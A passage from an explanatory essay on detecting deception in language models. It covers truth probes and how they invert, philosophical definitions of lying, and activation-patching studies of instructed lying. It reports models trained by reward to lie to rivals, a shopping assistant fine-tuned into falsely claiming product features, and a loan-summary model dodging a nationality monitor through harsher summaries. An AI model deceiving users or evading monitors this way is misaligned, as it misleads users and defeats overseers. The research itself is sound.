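That second probe failed a different test. In one question, the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the researchers supplied either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The probe's AUROC on such questions was 0.105, so it nearly always ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. It seems to have learned partly to detect whether an answer followed instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues then added training examples in which the instructions required a false answer. The new probe scored 0.976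 on the characters and 1.000 on the formatting test.

Even a probe that passes these tests might fail on a model with a different reason to lie. Cooney tested detectors on 13 models that were trained to conceal their beliefs but revealed them in their written reasoning. Every activation-based detector did much worse on these models than on models that were simply told to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

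### How a probe can get deception backwards

A probe can read truth perfectly while a model is being honest, but score well below chance once the model starts to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that this result can arise from the examples used to train the probe, so the low score alone doesn't establish that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu had models play a game in which the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message, gives the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the model answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter means 1.

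Some of the models learned deception through rewards. In the original scheme, a model gained 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for lying to one. It gained 1.5 points for lying to a rival and lost 2 for telling a rival the truth. Other models had no such training, only an instruction to deceive rivals.

With allies, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on these trials gets identical labels whether researchers intend it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this ambiguity in the training data "perfect aliasing". With rivals, the true value and the prescribed answer are always opposites, so if the probe has an AUROC of *x* for the truth on those trials, it must have an AUROC of 1 − *x* for the prescribed answer.

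Jayabahu compared probes trained only on ally trials with probes trained on both ally and rival trials. Both used the same activations, taken from the model's last layer just before it answered. The table gives their AUROCs for the true value on held-out rival trials.

| Model and how it came to deceive | Rivals given a false answer | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
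| Gemma 2 9B, rewards (average of three training runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, revised rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instructions | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructions | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The 0.006 in the first row means that the ally-only probe ranked almost every pair of rival trials backwards. The same probe would score 0.994 at detecting the prescribed answer. The true value could still be read, since the probe trained on both kinds of trial ranked every pair correctly. Reversing the ally-only probe would also correct its readings for rivals, but it would make its readings for allies wrong.

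The Mistral model in the last row had learned to give every rival the same value, which was false about half the time. Its ally-only probe did not invert, so training a probe only on honest examples makes it unclear what the probe measures but doesn't always make it fail.

Testing a probe on additional honest examples does not resolve the ambiguity. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions for dealing with rivals and trained a new probe for each wording, using only trials with allies. The new probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, whereas a fixed probe trained under one reference wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other wordings. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had been right on every ally trial they were tested on.

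The mixed probes were trained on about 700 examples and the ally-only probes on about 350. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers, so we don't know how much of the mixed probes' improvement came from including rivals and how much from having more data.

A bigger limitation is that the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu made some models infer the value, for example from a prompt saying that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the value is 1 only if the first is shorter. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe could read a stated value by layer 4. When the model had to infer the value, a mixed probe still performed at chance at layer 16 but later reached 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. However, none of the models deceived rivals reliably on this harder version. The Sydney exchange is more like the harder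 version, since the user mentions only the wrong city and the chatbot has to recall the capital.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Jayabahu says explicitly that the results show that the truth can be decoded, not that the models believed or used it. The results therefore don't establish that the models meet Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth condition, use, which requires a model to tend to rely on a representation as an agent relies on its beliefs. An encyclopedia doesn't meet this condition, because it contains the information that Canberra is the capital of Australia but doesn't act on it.

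Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and seeing how the model's output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine someone asking a model to recommend the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If researchers make the model represent "75 is bigger than 50" as false, and it then recommends the $75 player on the grounds that it is cheaper, the representation was probably guiding its advice.

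Marks and Tegmark asked Llama 2 13B to label statements true or false while they pushed its activations along a truth direction. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a model that labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. One direction, found by averaging, scored 0.85 for shifting labels from false to true and 0.97 for the reverse. Directions from standard probes, which classified the statements about equally well, scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

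A direction can also influence a model's answers even if it measures truth poorly. The direction that separated likely from unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this. An intervention that changes a model's answers is therefore evidence that the direction matters, but determining what it represents still requires testing its accuracy and coherence.

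In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined Bürger and his co-authors' probe in a model instructed to answer incorrectly. They broke the activations into thousands of components, called features, and ranked them twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and once by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

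Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Much of what the probe read therefore had little effect on what the model said. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In one set of 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

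Information that a probe can read sometimes seems to have no effect on the model's output. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studied models predicting the output of a random process with hidden states. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, a probe could recover the correct probabilities for those states, but replacing the activations that carried them did not change the output as expected.

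Jayabahu found a similar gap. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma model along the mixed probe's direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. On trials where the value was 1, pushing the Gemma model that had only been told to deceive along that direction gave between 37% and 52% truthful answers. Pushing it along the ally-only probe's direction gave between 16% and 93%, although that probe was much worse at reading the truth. These tests pushed the model the same way on every trial, so they can't distinguish a general bias towards one answer from real use of the truth.

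In the Sydney exchange, researchers could make the chatbot represent "Sydney is the capital" as true just before it answers. If it wants to mislead the user, it should switch to "Canberra", which it now represents as false, but if it only wants to agree, it should still say "Sydney". The representation could therefore be a belief even if the answer doesn't change, just as someone who agrees with everything her boss says may have beliefs that don't affect those conversations. Researchers would have to test whether changing the representation affects other behavior, such as which city the chatbot books a flight to.

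### Checks before calling a mismatch a divergence of beliefs

If a probe reads "false" while a chatbot asserts that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the simplest explanation is that the probe has made a mistake. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 95% of true statements and 95% of false ones, and a chatbot asserts something it represents as false in 1% of its answers and is otherwise correct. In 10,000 answers, the probe flags 95 of the 100 false ones but also 495 of the 9,900 true ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. High accuracy can also be misleading in itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check in which researchers train a probe on words with random labels. If the probe learns these almost as well as the real labels, its success on the real ones may come from memorising particular words.

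The chatbot may also have no belief about the matter. A probe returns a score for every sentence, including "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even". To check, researchers can ask the chatbot for the capital of Australia many times, in different words and without a user suggesting an answer. If it says "Sydney" half the time, ignorance explains the mismatch better than a hidden belief that the capital is Canberra.

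If a probe tracks what most people would say, a chatbot that sincerely corrected a popular mistake would appear to be lying. Common misconceptions make a useful test, because a probe for truth and a probe for popular opinion should disagree about them. But researchers can use only misconceptions that somebody has already corrected, so a probe that tracks expert opinion would still pass the test.

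A probe that tracks the answer the chatbot is about to give would usually hide a divergence between what the chatbot believes and what it says, because it would label "Sydney" as true whenever the chatbot was going to say it. The probe could also show a false divergence. Software picks each token partly by chance, so a chatbot that gave "Canberra" a 60% probability might still say "Sydney". The probe's reading would then contradict the assertion without reflecting any belief. Researchers can check for this by looking at the probabilities of both answers, and by training the probe on examples where the truth and the expected answer differ. That training requires labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

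## What a desire to mislead requires

Suppose a truth probe passes all of these checks and marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false while the chatbot asserts it. We can then be fairly confident that the chatbot has said something it believes is false, but not that it wanted to mislead its user. Actors and novelists often say things they believe are false without wanting anyone to believe them.

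A desire to mislead is a desire for someone to form or keep a belief that the desirer thinks is false. Philosophers have mostly studied it as part of lying and deceiving, so their definitions of those acts are a good place to start.

### Lying, deceiving and making a mistake

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), lying traditionally means telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that they believe it. Deceiving traditionally means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

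A lie doesn't have to deceive anyone. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards find him there. Ibbieta lied, but the guards ended up with a true belief.

People can also deceive without lying. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She replies that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. A truth probe would detect no divergence between what the speaker says and what she believes, because she believes every word. A chatbot could therefore want to mislead its user without asserting anything it represents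 as false.

If Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, she gives him a false belief. Some philosophers say that she deceived him by mistake, while many others say that deception has to be intentional. Either way, Steffi had no desire to mislead Paul, because she believed what she told him.

Philosophers also disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Suppose a student tells the dean that she didn't plagiarise, although she knows that the dean knows she did. Roy Sorensen counts this as a lie, because he thinks lying is just asserting what one doesn't believe. Others reply that the student isn't asserting anything. Jennifer Saul discusses a similar case, in which citizens of a totalitarian state are forced to repeat official falsehoods to listeners who don't believe them either. On Sorensen's definition, a chatbot that asserts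 something it takes to be false is lying whatever it wants, so a detector could catch every such lie without revealing what the chatbot wants.

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that is neither honest nor a lie, because the speaker doesn't care whether it is true. For example, a student who hasn't done the reading may say whatever sounds impressive in order to seem knowledgeable. In Frankfurt's view, the bullshitter need not intend to deceive us about the facts, but does misrepresent what he is trying to do.

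In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) distinguish "soft" bullshit, which only requires a lack of concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers built it to produce convincing text and not to represent the world. Probing experiments complicate this argument, since they suggest that models represent whether many statements are true. But a model could represent the truth and still say things without regard to it.

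Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure how closely a model's claims depend on its beliefs. For each statement, they compare the probability *p* that the model gives to its being true with the model's explicit claim, which they score as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". They then calculate a correlation,

*r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average values of *p* for the statements that the model calls true and false, σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the proportion of statements that it calls true. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |*r*|.

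Suppose a model gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two others a probability of 0.1. If it calls the first pair true and the second pair false, then *r* = (0.8 / 0.4) × 0.5 = 1, and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, *r* is −1 and the index is again 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as much as an honest speaker's do. If it calls one statement from each pair true, *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

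The index doesn't always distinguish indifference from selective lying. The models in Jayabahu's game told allies the truth and rivals the opposite. If we pooled equal numbers of answers to allies and rivals, the correlation would be close to 0 and the models would look indifferent to the truth, although every answer depended on it. Also, Liang and colleagues estimated *p* from the first-token probabilities of the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, so *p* is closer to a stated belief from another occasion than to a probed belief.

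In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, an AI shopping assistant based on Llama 3 8B helped customers who wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. When they told it that the product lacked the feature, it claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before fine-tuning for user satisfaction and 67.9% of the time afterward. When they gave it no information about the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. They concluded that the fine-tuning had reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it had confused the model about what was true.

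The cases with missing information resemble an example that philosophers use against the traditional definition of deceiving. Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Thomas Carson, among others, thinks that Michael deceived Gertrude. But Michael didn't believe the bridge was dangerous, so he had no desire to mislead her in the sense defined above. Likewise, an assistant that promised a feature without representing the product as lacking it would have no such desire.

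### Definitions that leave out the speaker's mind

People who regulate or audit chatbots often prefer to define deception without mentioning the chatbot's beliefs or desires. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move its addressee's beliefs about some question further from the ones she would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think about it. The definition covers true but misleading statements as well as false ones. Tarsney argues that a system able to talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous whatever is happening inside it. He also expects models' desires to be significantly harder to identify than their beliefs.

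*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing chatbots, also leaves intention out of its definition of deception, because auditors can't identify a chatbot's intention from a transcript. It counts a claim as deceptive if the claim conflicts with, or goes beyond, the facts and documents that the auditors treat as correct.

Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, holds that the capacity to deceive requires at least that a system can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. But Dung's notion of a goal is undemanding, since a system has a goal if attributing it to the system helps us explain or predict its behaviour.

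Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* gives two examples to show what such definitions miss. In the first, it is Monday, but Mary believes it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. She tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar, and he makes fun of her for not knowing the days of the week. Mary hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe her. Mary has only made a mistake, but Tarsney's definition would make her statement deceptive, because it moves John away from what he would believe if he had the right information. Her behaviour also fits Dung's condition, since John's false belief serves her goal of not being mocked.

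In the other example, a chatbot is trained on internet forum posts claiming that there is a seahorse emoji. There isn't one, but the model comes to represent the claim as true. When a user asks about the emoji, the model answers that it exists and links to one of the posts as evidence. This moves the user further from the truth, and if we also credit the model with a goal of pleasing users, convincing them may serve that goal. But the model's answer matches what it represents as true. A good truth probe would classify the claim as true, so we would have no divergence to explain.

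These examples don't refute Tarsney or Dung. As Thormann acknowledges, Tarsney was defining deceptive statements and Dung was defining a minimal capacity, and Dung agrees that if a system has beliefs, they matter more than its goals. But neither definition is enough on its own to show that a model wanted to mislead someone.

Some definitions of deception take some account of the speaker's point of view without examining its internal states. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls an algorithm deceptive if it causes someone to accept a falsehood but does not itself operate as though the falsehood were true. This definition compares what the user comes to accept with the algorithm's enacted belief. A chatbot would meet it by convincing its user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then booking a flight to Canberra for someone who wanted to visit the capital.

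### Thormann's definition

Thormann tries to put beliefs and desires back into the definition without assuming that AI systems have them in the full human sense. The definition uses simpler states called "g-beliefs" and "g-desires" ("g" for "generalized"). A g-belief that *p* and a g-desire that *q* together cause behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true. They must also combine flexibly, so that changing one while keeping the other can change the behaviour.

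A thermostat just about qualifies, because its reading and its target temperature together determine whether the heating comes on, and either can change without the other. A table doesn't qualify, even if its designer gave it four legs so that people could sit at it, because it can't do anything differently. An animal's alarm call that always triggers the same response doesn't qualify either, because nothing in it separates information about the predator from the urge to flee.

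With these states in hand, Thormann says that an entity strategically deceives another agent about *p* if and only if:

1. its behaviour causes the agent to g-believe *p*, which is false, or prevents the agent from coming to g-believe that *p* is false;
2. it g-believes that *p* is false;
3. the behaviour results from a g-desire that the agent g-believe *p* (or not g-believe that *p* is false), together with a g-belief that the behaviour will have this effect.

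The requirement that the deceiver g-believe that *p* is false rules out Mary and the seahorse model. Another requirement is that the deception succeed, meaning that the agent ends up with a false belief or misses a true one. If only this requirement is unmet, Thormann calls the case *attempted* strategic deception, and an attempt is enough for a desire to mislead.

The last condition is the most demanding. In the Sydney exchange, the chatbot would have to aim to give the user a particular belief about Australia and represent that saying "Sydney" will produce that belief. A thermostat cannot meet this condition because its states concern only temperatures.

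Even a thermostat has g-desires, so a chatbot could meet the whole definition without having desires in the ordinary sense. The definition is more useful for ruling out a desire to mislead. If a chatbot has no state that even roughly plays the role of wanting its user to believe something false, it presumably has no full desire to mislead either.

### From a divergence to a desire

We can now set out what it would take to get from a divergence between probed and stated belief to a desire to mislead:

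1. The model represents *p* as false.
2. It asserts *p*.
3. The representation helped to produce the assertion.
4. It did so because the listener would come to believe *p*.

If all four are true and the model has desires at all, it is reasonable to conclude that the model wanted the listener to believe something it took to be false. A truth probe and a transcript can support only the first two.

Evidence that the model represents *p* as false comes from probes that pass the tests already described, or from what the model says on other occasions. The second kind is risky because a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity. The difficulty disappeared when they told it to *pretend*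 to be Qwen. They suspect that the original prompt had changed the model's belief about which model it was. If so, a researcher who relied on what Gemini says about itself in other conversations would mistake a sincere answer for a lie. A probe that reads the model's activations during the same conversation avoids this problem, as long as the probe still works in that conversation.

We can't always tell from a transcript whether a model asserts *p*, because the model may be playing a part. Smith and colleagues discuss a test in which the prompt tells a model that it is a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House, and that it alone knows about a security breach. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but surrounded its answer with descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked Gemini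 who was most likely to write prompts like those in this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It seems to have treated the exercise as fiction. If so, it was not asserting that the facility was secure, any more than a novelist writing the same scene would have been.

The next step is to show that the representation helped produce the assertion, which researchers can test by intervening on the representation. If Pandey's "registered-but-overridden" account of sycophancy is right, the representation of the user's error may play no part in causing the model to agree.

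Even when the representation helps to produce the assertion, it may do so in the wrong way. Dennis Stampe describes a nervous tennis player whose belief about what causes double faults makes him serve one without wanting to. Similarly, if people gave high ratings during fine-tuning to warm, reassuring answers whenever a user had made an embarrassing mistake, a chatbot might learn to reassure users whenever it detects an error, including by saying "Yes, that's right." If a user then said that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the chatbot's representation that it is not would cause it to agree, without any desire that the user believe it.

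One can reply to Stampe that causing double faults is not the function of the player's belief, but this reply helps less with the chatbot. In the imagined case, training selected the representation of an error partly because it triggers reassurance, so triggering reassurance may well be part of its function. Before attributing a desire to mislead, we would have to know whether training rewarded giving the user a false belief or only using a comforting tone.

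### Reflexes and tactics

Smith and colleagues adapt a classification of animal deception that helps with the last premise. In passive deception, the animal does nothing in particular. A stick insect, for example, looks like a stick all the time. In conditioned deception, a cue triggers a misleading response, which may be innate or learned. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. In tactical deception, which they also call complex deception, an agent acts because of the effect its action will have on another's mind. A poker player bluffs so that her opponent will think she has a better hand than she does.

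A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out could belong to either of the last two groups. It may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go, or it may simply have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Smith and colleagues suggest looking at what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence of a conditioned response.

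Many misleading models may resemble the whining dog. Researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice, and Smith and colleagues think it is probably producing a trained response to the name instead of trying to get Alice to believe anything. They are less sure about a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to avoid the penalty by describing applicants from disfavoured groups more critically. The model might have been planning to conceal something, or it might just have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for those applicants. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the task was so narrow.

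The word "because" in the last premise can obscure this difference. Opossums play dead *because* it fools predators, in the sense that opossums whose predators were fooled were more likely to survive. Similarly, a chatbot might have learned to agree with users because users who believed they were right rated agreement more highly. Their beliefs would explain how the habit arose, even if the chatbot doesn't represent its current user's beliefs. Attributing a desire to mislead requires that the effect the chatbot expects its answer to have on the current user influences that answer.

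Thormann thinks there is not yet enough evidence for that kind of influence. Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a model stories in which a character comes to believe something, and trained probes that could read from the model's activations both what the character believed and whether that belief was true. This suggests that models can represent other agents' beliefs, but not that they represent how their own answers will change those beliefs. Thormann proposes checking whether the model, at the last token of a deceptive answer, represents that the listener is acquiring a false belief, and then disrupting that representation. If the model became worse at deceiving, the representation would probably have been helping it deceive.

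Such an experiment might find nothing even in a model that does want to mislead. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* describes a case in which a single variable inside the model corresponds to a state such as deceiving, but this is only one possibility. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves and often plays a tactic called a discovered attack. Opponents can rely on this pattern, but the program need not contain anything that represents discovered attacks.

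A model's other behaviour can also be evidence against a desire to mislead. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the right answer would help them build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with only a letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted the user to believe the wrong answer would have had good reason not to reveal this. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model was caught between refusing and following the instruction, but they add that it might have wanted to deceive the user and been unable to suppress its usual disclaimer.

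### What each desire predicts

The test with the sceptical dog owner suggests a way to distinguish desires that produce the same answer. In a variant of the Sydney exchange, the chatbot is also instructed to give the user a false answer. It represents Canberra as the capital, and the user will believe whatever it says. If it answers "Sydney", it may want to agree with the user, follow the instruction or mislead the user.

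We can then make two changes, one at a time. First, we intervene on the chatbot's activations so that it represents Sydney as the capital. Second, we leave its original representation of the capital unchanged but tell it that the user will conclude the opposite of whatever it says.

| Desire | Neither change | Truth representation flipped | Listener disbelieves the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| To inform | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |
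| To agree with the user | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| To comply with the instruction to lie | Sydney | Canberra | Sydney |
| To mislead | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |

These entries follow from what each desire is, not from an experiment, and they assume the chatbot picks the answer it expects to satisfy that desire.

As we saw earlier, flipping the truth representation separates a desire to agree from a desire to mislead. It doesn't separate a desire to mislead from a desire to comply with the instruction, because a chatbot with either desire needs an answer it takes to be false, and after the flip that answer is "Canberra".

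When the user disbelieves the chatbot, misleading and complying require different answers. A chatbot instructed to answer falsely can still comply by saying "Sydney", which is false whether or not anyone believes it. But a chatbot that wants the user to believe the answer is Sydney has to say "Canberra". This is a double bluff, as in a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Pavel says he is going to Pinsk, and Trofim calls him a liar for trying to make him think he is going to Minsk when he really is going to Pinsk. Conversely, a chatbot that wants this user to believe the truth must say something false.

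We can roughly estimate the probability of each desire using the same illustrative settings as before, including a β of 4 and 95% confidence in whichever city the chatbot represents as the capital. Suppose it answers "Sydney" at first and "Canberra" after each change. If the four desires start out equally likely, agreeing, complying and misleading each have a probability of about 33% after the first answer. The answer after the flip lowers agreeing to about 1% and leaves complying and misleading at about 49.5% each. The answer to the disbelieving user then raises misleading to 97%. If misleading instead had a prior of 1%, with the rest divided equally among the other desires, it would end up at about 52%, compared with about 2% after the original Sydney exchange alone.

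The result is weaker if the user will ignore the chatbot instead of believing the opposite of what it says. As before, a chatbot that wants to mislead would then give each answer about half the time, while one that is complying should still nearly always say "Sydney". Researchers would need many trials to see the difference.

If the instruction were to *convince* the user that Sydney is the capital, a compliant chatbot would have a reason to care what the user believes. It would then say "Canberra" to the disbelieving user, and might want to mislead the user in order to follow the instruction. A trained reflex could also produce the results in the row for complying. If detecting an error triggers agreement, as with the imagined reassuring chatbot, flipping the representation might change the answer, but the listener's disbelief would not change it.

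The table also leaves out what may be the most ordinary kind of liar. The car dealer who tells a buyer that the brakes work, knowing that they don't, wants the buyer to believe him but would be happy for the claim to be true. If he came to believe that the brakes did work, he would say the same thing. If he knew that the buyer would conclude the opposite of whatever he said, he would say that the brakes were faulty. A chatbot that wanted to persuade its user that Sydney is the capital, whatever the truth, would say "Sydney" at first, "Sydney" after the flip and "Canberra" to a disbelieving user, a pattern that matches none of the table's four rows.

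The dealer still has a desire to mislead, since he wants the buyer to believe something that he himself thinks is false. He also satisfies the second and third conditions of Thormann's definition. But his knowledge that the brakes are faulty doesn't help cause his assertion, so the argument from divergence fails. Meeting the four premises is therefore only one way to have a desire to mislead, and a model that fails the third may still have one. If researchers' only test were to flip the truth representation, they would mistake a chatbot like the dealer for one that merely wants to agree. The dealer's knowledge would be more likely to show in his other actions, such as steering the buyer away from a mechanic.

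In the test with a disbelieving listener, a chatbot may switch to "Canberra" only because it takes the user's expression of doubt as a request to correct itself. Researchers could instead mention the user's distrust in the system prompt. They could also include questions that the chatbot first answered correctly, since a chatbot that only wanted to correct its mistakes would have no reason to change those answers. They should also check that the chatbot can predict what such a user will conclude, because otherwise it might keep saying "Sydney" even if it wanted to mislead.

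## Instructed lying: asserting a falsehood on request

The simplest way to make a model assert something it represents as false is to tell it to. Researchers then know which answers are meant to be lies and can compare them with honest answers to the same questions. But instructed lying is weak evidence that the model wants to mislead anyone, because the person who asks for a falsehood already knows the answer will be false.

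### The standard set-up

Researchers instruct the model to answer truthfully in one system prompt and falsely in another. They ask the same questions under both prompts and record the activations. Since the questions don't change, differences between the two runs come from the instruction.

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, told Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat to lie when asked whether simple statements about cities, animals and other topics were true or false. To rule out honest mistakes, they kept only statements that a smaller model from the same family had judged correctly with a probability above 85%.

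Campbell and his co-authors had difficulty getting the larger model to lie reliably. They looked only at the next token, and a lying model put filler such as "That's simple!" before "True" more often than before "False", so it seemed to favour "False" whatever the statement. They solved this by writing the start of the answer themselves, up to the point where the model had to choose between "True" and "False". With the best prompts, the model answered correctly more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and less than 5% of the time when told to lie.

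A model that ignored the truth would answer about half of true-or-false questions correctly. To get 95% of them wrong, it needs as much information about which statements are true as it would need to get 95% right. But a chatbot told to give a false answer to an open question, such as what the capital of Australia is, could pick one of a hundred cities at random and succeed 99% of the time without representing anything about Canberra. Consistently wrong answers to true-or-false questions are therefore better evidence than wrong answers to open questions that a model chose a falsehood *because* it was false.

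### How the answer gets reversed

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Campbell and colleagues trained a separate truth probe on each head. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs, with up to 90% accuracy. After about layer 23 of 80, many did far worse than chance, with accuracy as low as 10%. This suggested that the lying model first estimated whether the statement was true and then negated its estimate.

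They tested this idea with activation patching, an intervention that copies activations from one run into another. On statements about science, the lying model was right 4.4% of the time. Copying in the outputs of 46 heads from the honest run, 0.9% of the total, raised this to 83%. Patching in the other direction lowered the honest model's accuracy from 96.2% to 19.5%. The researchers had chosen the heads using 50 of the science statements, and the effect was weaker on five other topics, where patching raised the lying model's accuracy to between 40% and 72%.

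In a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also found that only a few of the 64 heads in two middle layers contributed much to lying, and that setting their outputs to zero reduced it. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that, in the same model and in Gemma 2 9B, truthful and neutral instructions produced similar activations, while deceptive instructions produced clearly different ones.

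Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, traced the reversal layer by layer, using 156 different instructions to lie. At each layer, they found the average difference between the activations for true and false statements, once under the honest prompt (*d*ₕ) and once under the lying prompt (*d*ₗ). They then compared the two directions:

cosine similarity = (*d*ₕ · *d*ₗ) / (|*d*ₕ| |*d*ₗ|)

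This is 1 if the directions match and −1 if they are opposite. Once the model began to separate true statements from false ones, the two directions were roughly parallel. They rotated apart in the middle layers and were nearly opposite by the later layers.

The late reversal is unsurprising. If the last layers mostly encode the coming answer, a true statement will produce activations for "True" under the honest prompt and for "False" under the lying one, so the difference between true and false statements will change sign. This is also one way a probe trained on honest examples can give reversed results when the model lies. The early agreement is more informative because it suggests that the model represents the truth similarly whether or not it is about to lie.

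Yang and colleagues also patched heads, but replaced outputs in the honest run with averages from the lying run. Patching a handful of heads produced most of the shift towards the wrong answer, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. An average over many statements contains little information about whether any one of them is true, so these heads probably carry something like the instruction to answer falsely, which the model combines with its representation of the particular statement.

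That is close to what Thormann requires of g-beliefs and g-desires, which must produce behaviour together but be able to change separately. The model's answer changes if we change the statement but keep the instruction, or if we keep the statement but patch the heads. We can reasonably credit such a model with at least a g-desire to give a false answer.

This mechanism is not specific to deception, however. In another task, Yang and colleagues described an object's position from one person's viewpoint and asked a model where someone else would see it. The direction separating "left" from "right" rotated in the same way, even though the task called for a true answer. Rotation seems to occur when a model has to transform what it represents to fit a task. It also occurred when the researchers told a model to agree with users' mistakes, and in role-plays, such as one of a salesman with an incentive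 to overstate a product's quality.

### What detectors of requested lies detect

If probes could detect a desire to mislead, we wouldn't need to infer one from the mechanism. Researchers have tried something like this in several experiments by training probes on requested lies.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for either the right or the wrong answer to exam questions, then trained probes on the last token's activations to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Their accuracy was 70% to 80% on ordinary models with 7 billion or more, and over 90% on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason.

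The researchers then removed the direction each probe had found, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. They found about 20 useful directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones, so no single direction marked deceptive arguments. They acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not produce true deception. A student assigned the weaker side of a debate can argue for a claim she thinks is false without wanting anyone to believe it.

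Other probes are meant to detect the intention behind an answer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that compare the same words under two instructions. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. Both continue with the beginning of a statement, such as "The blue whale is the…". The researchers leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true.

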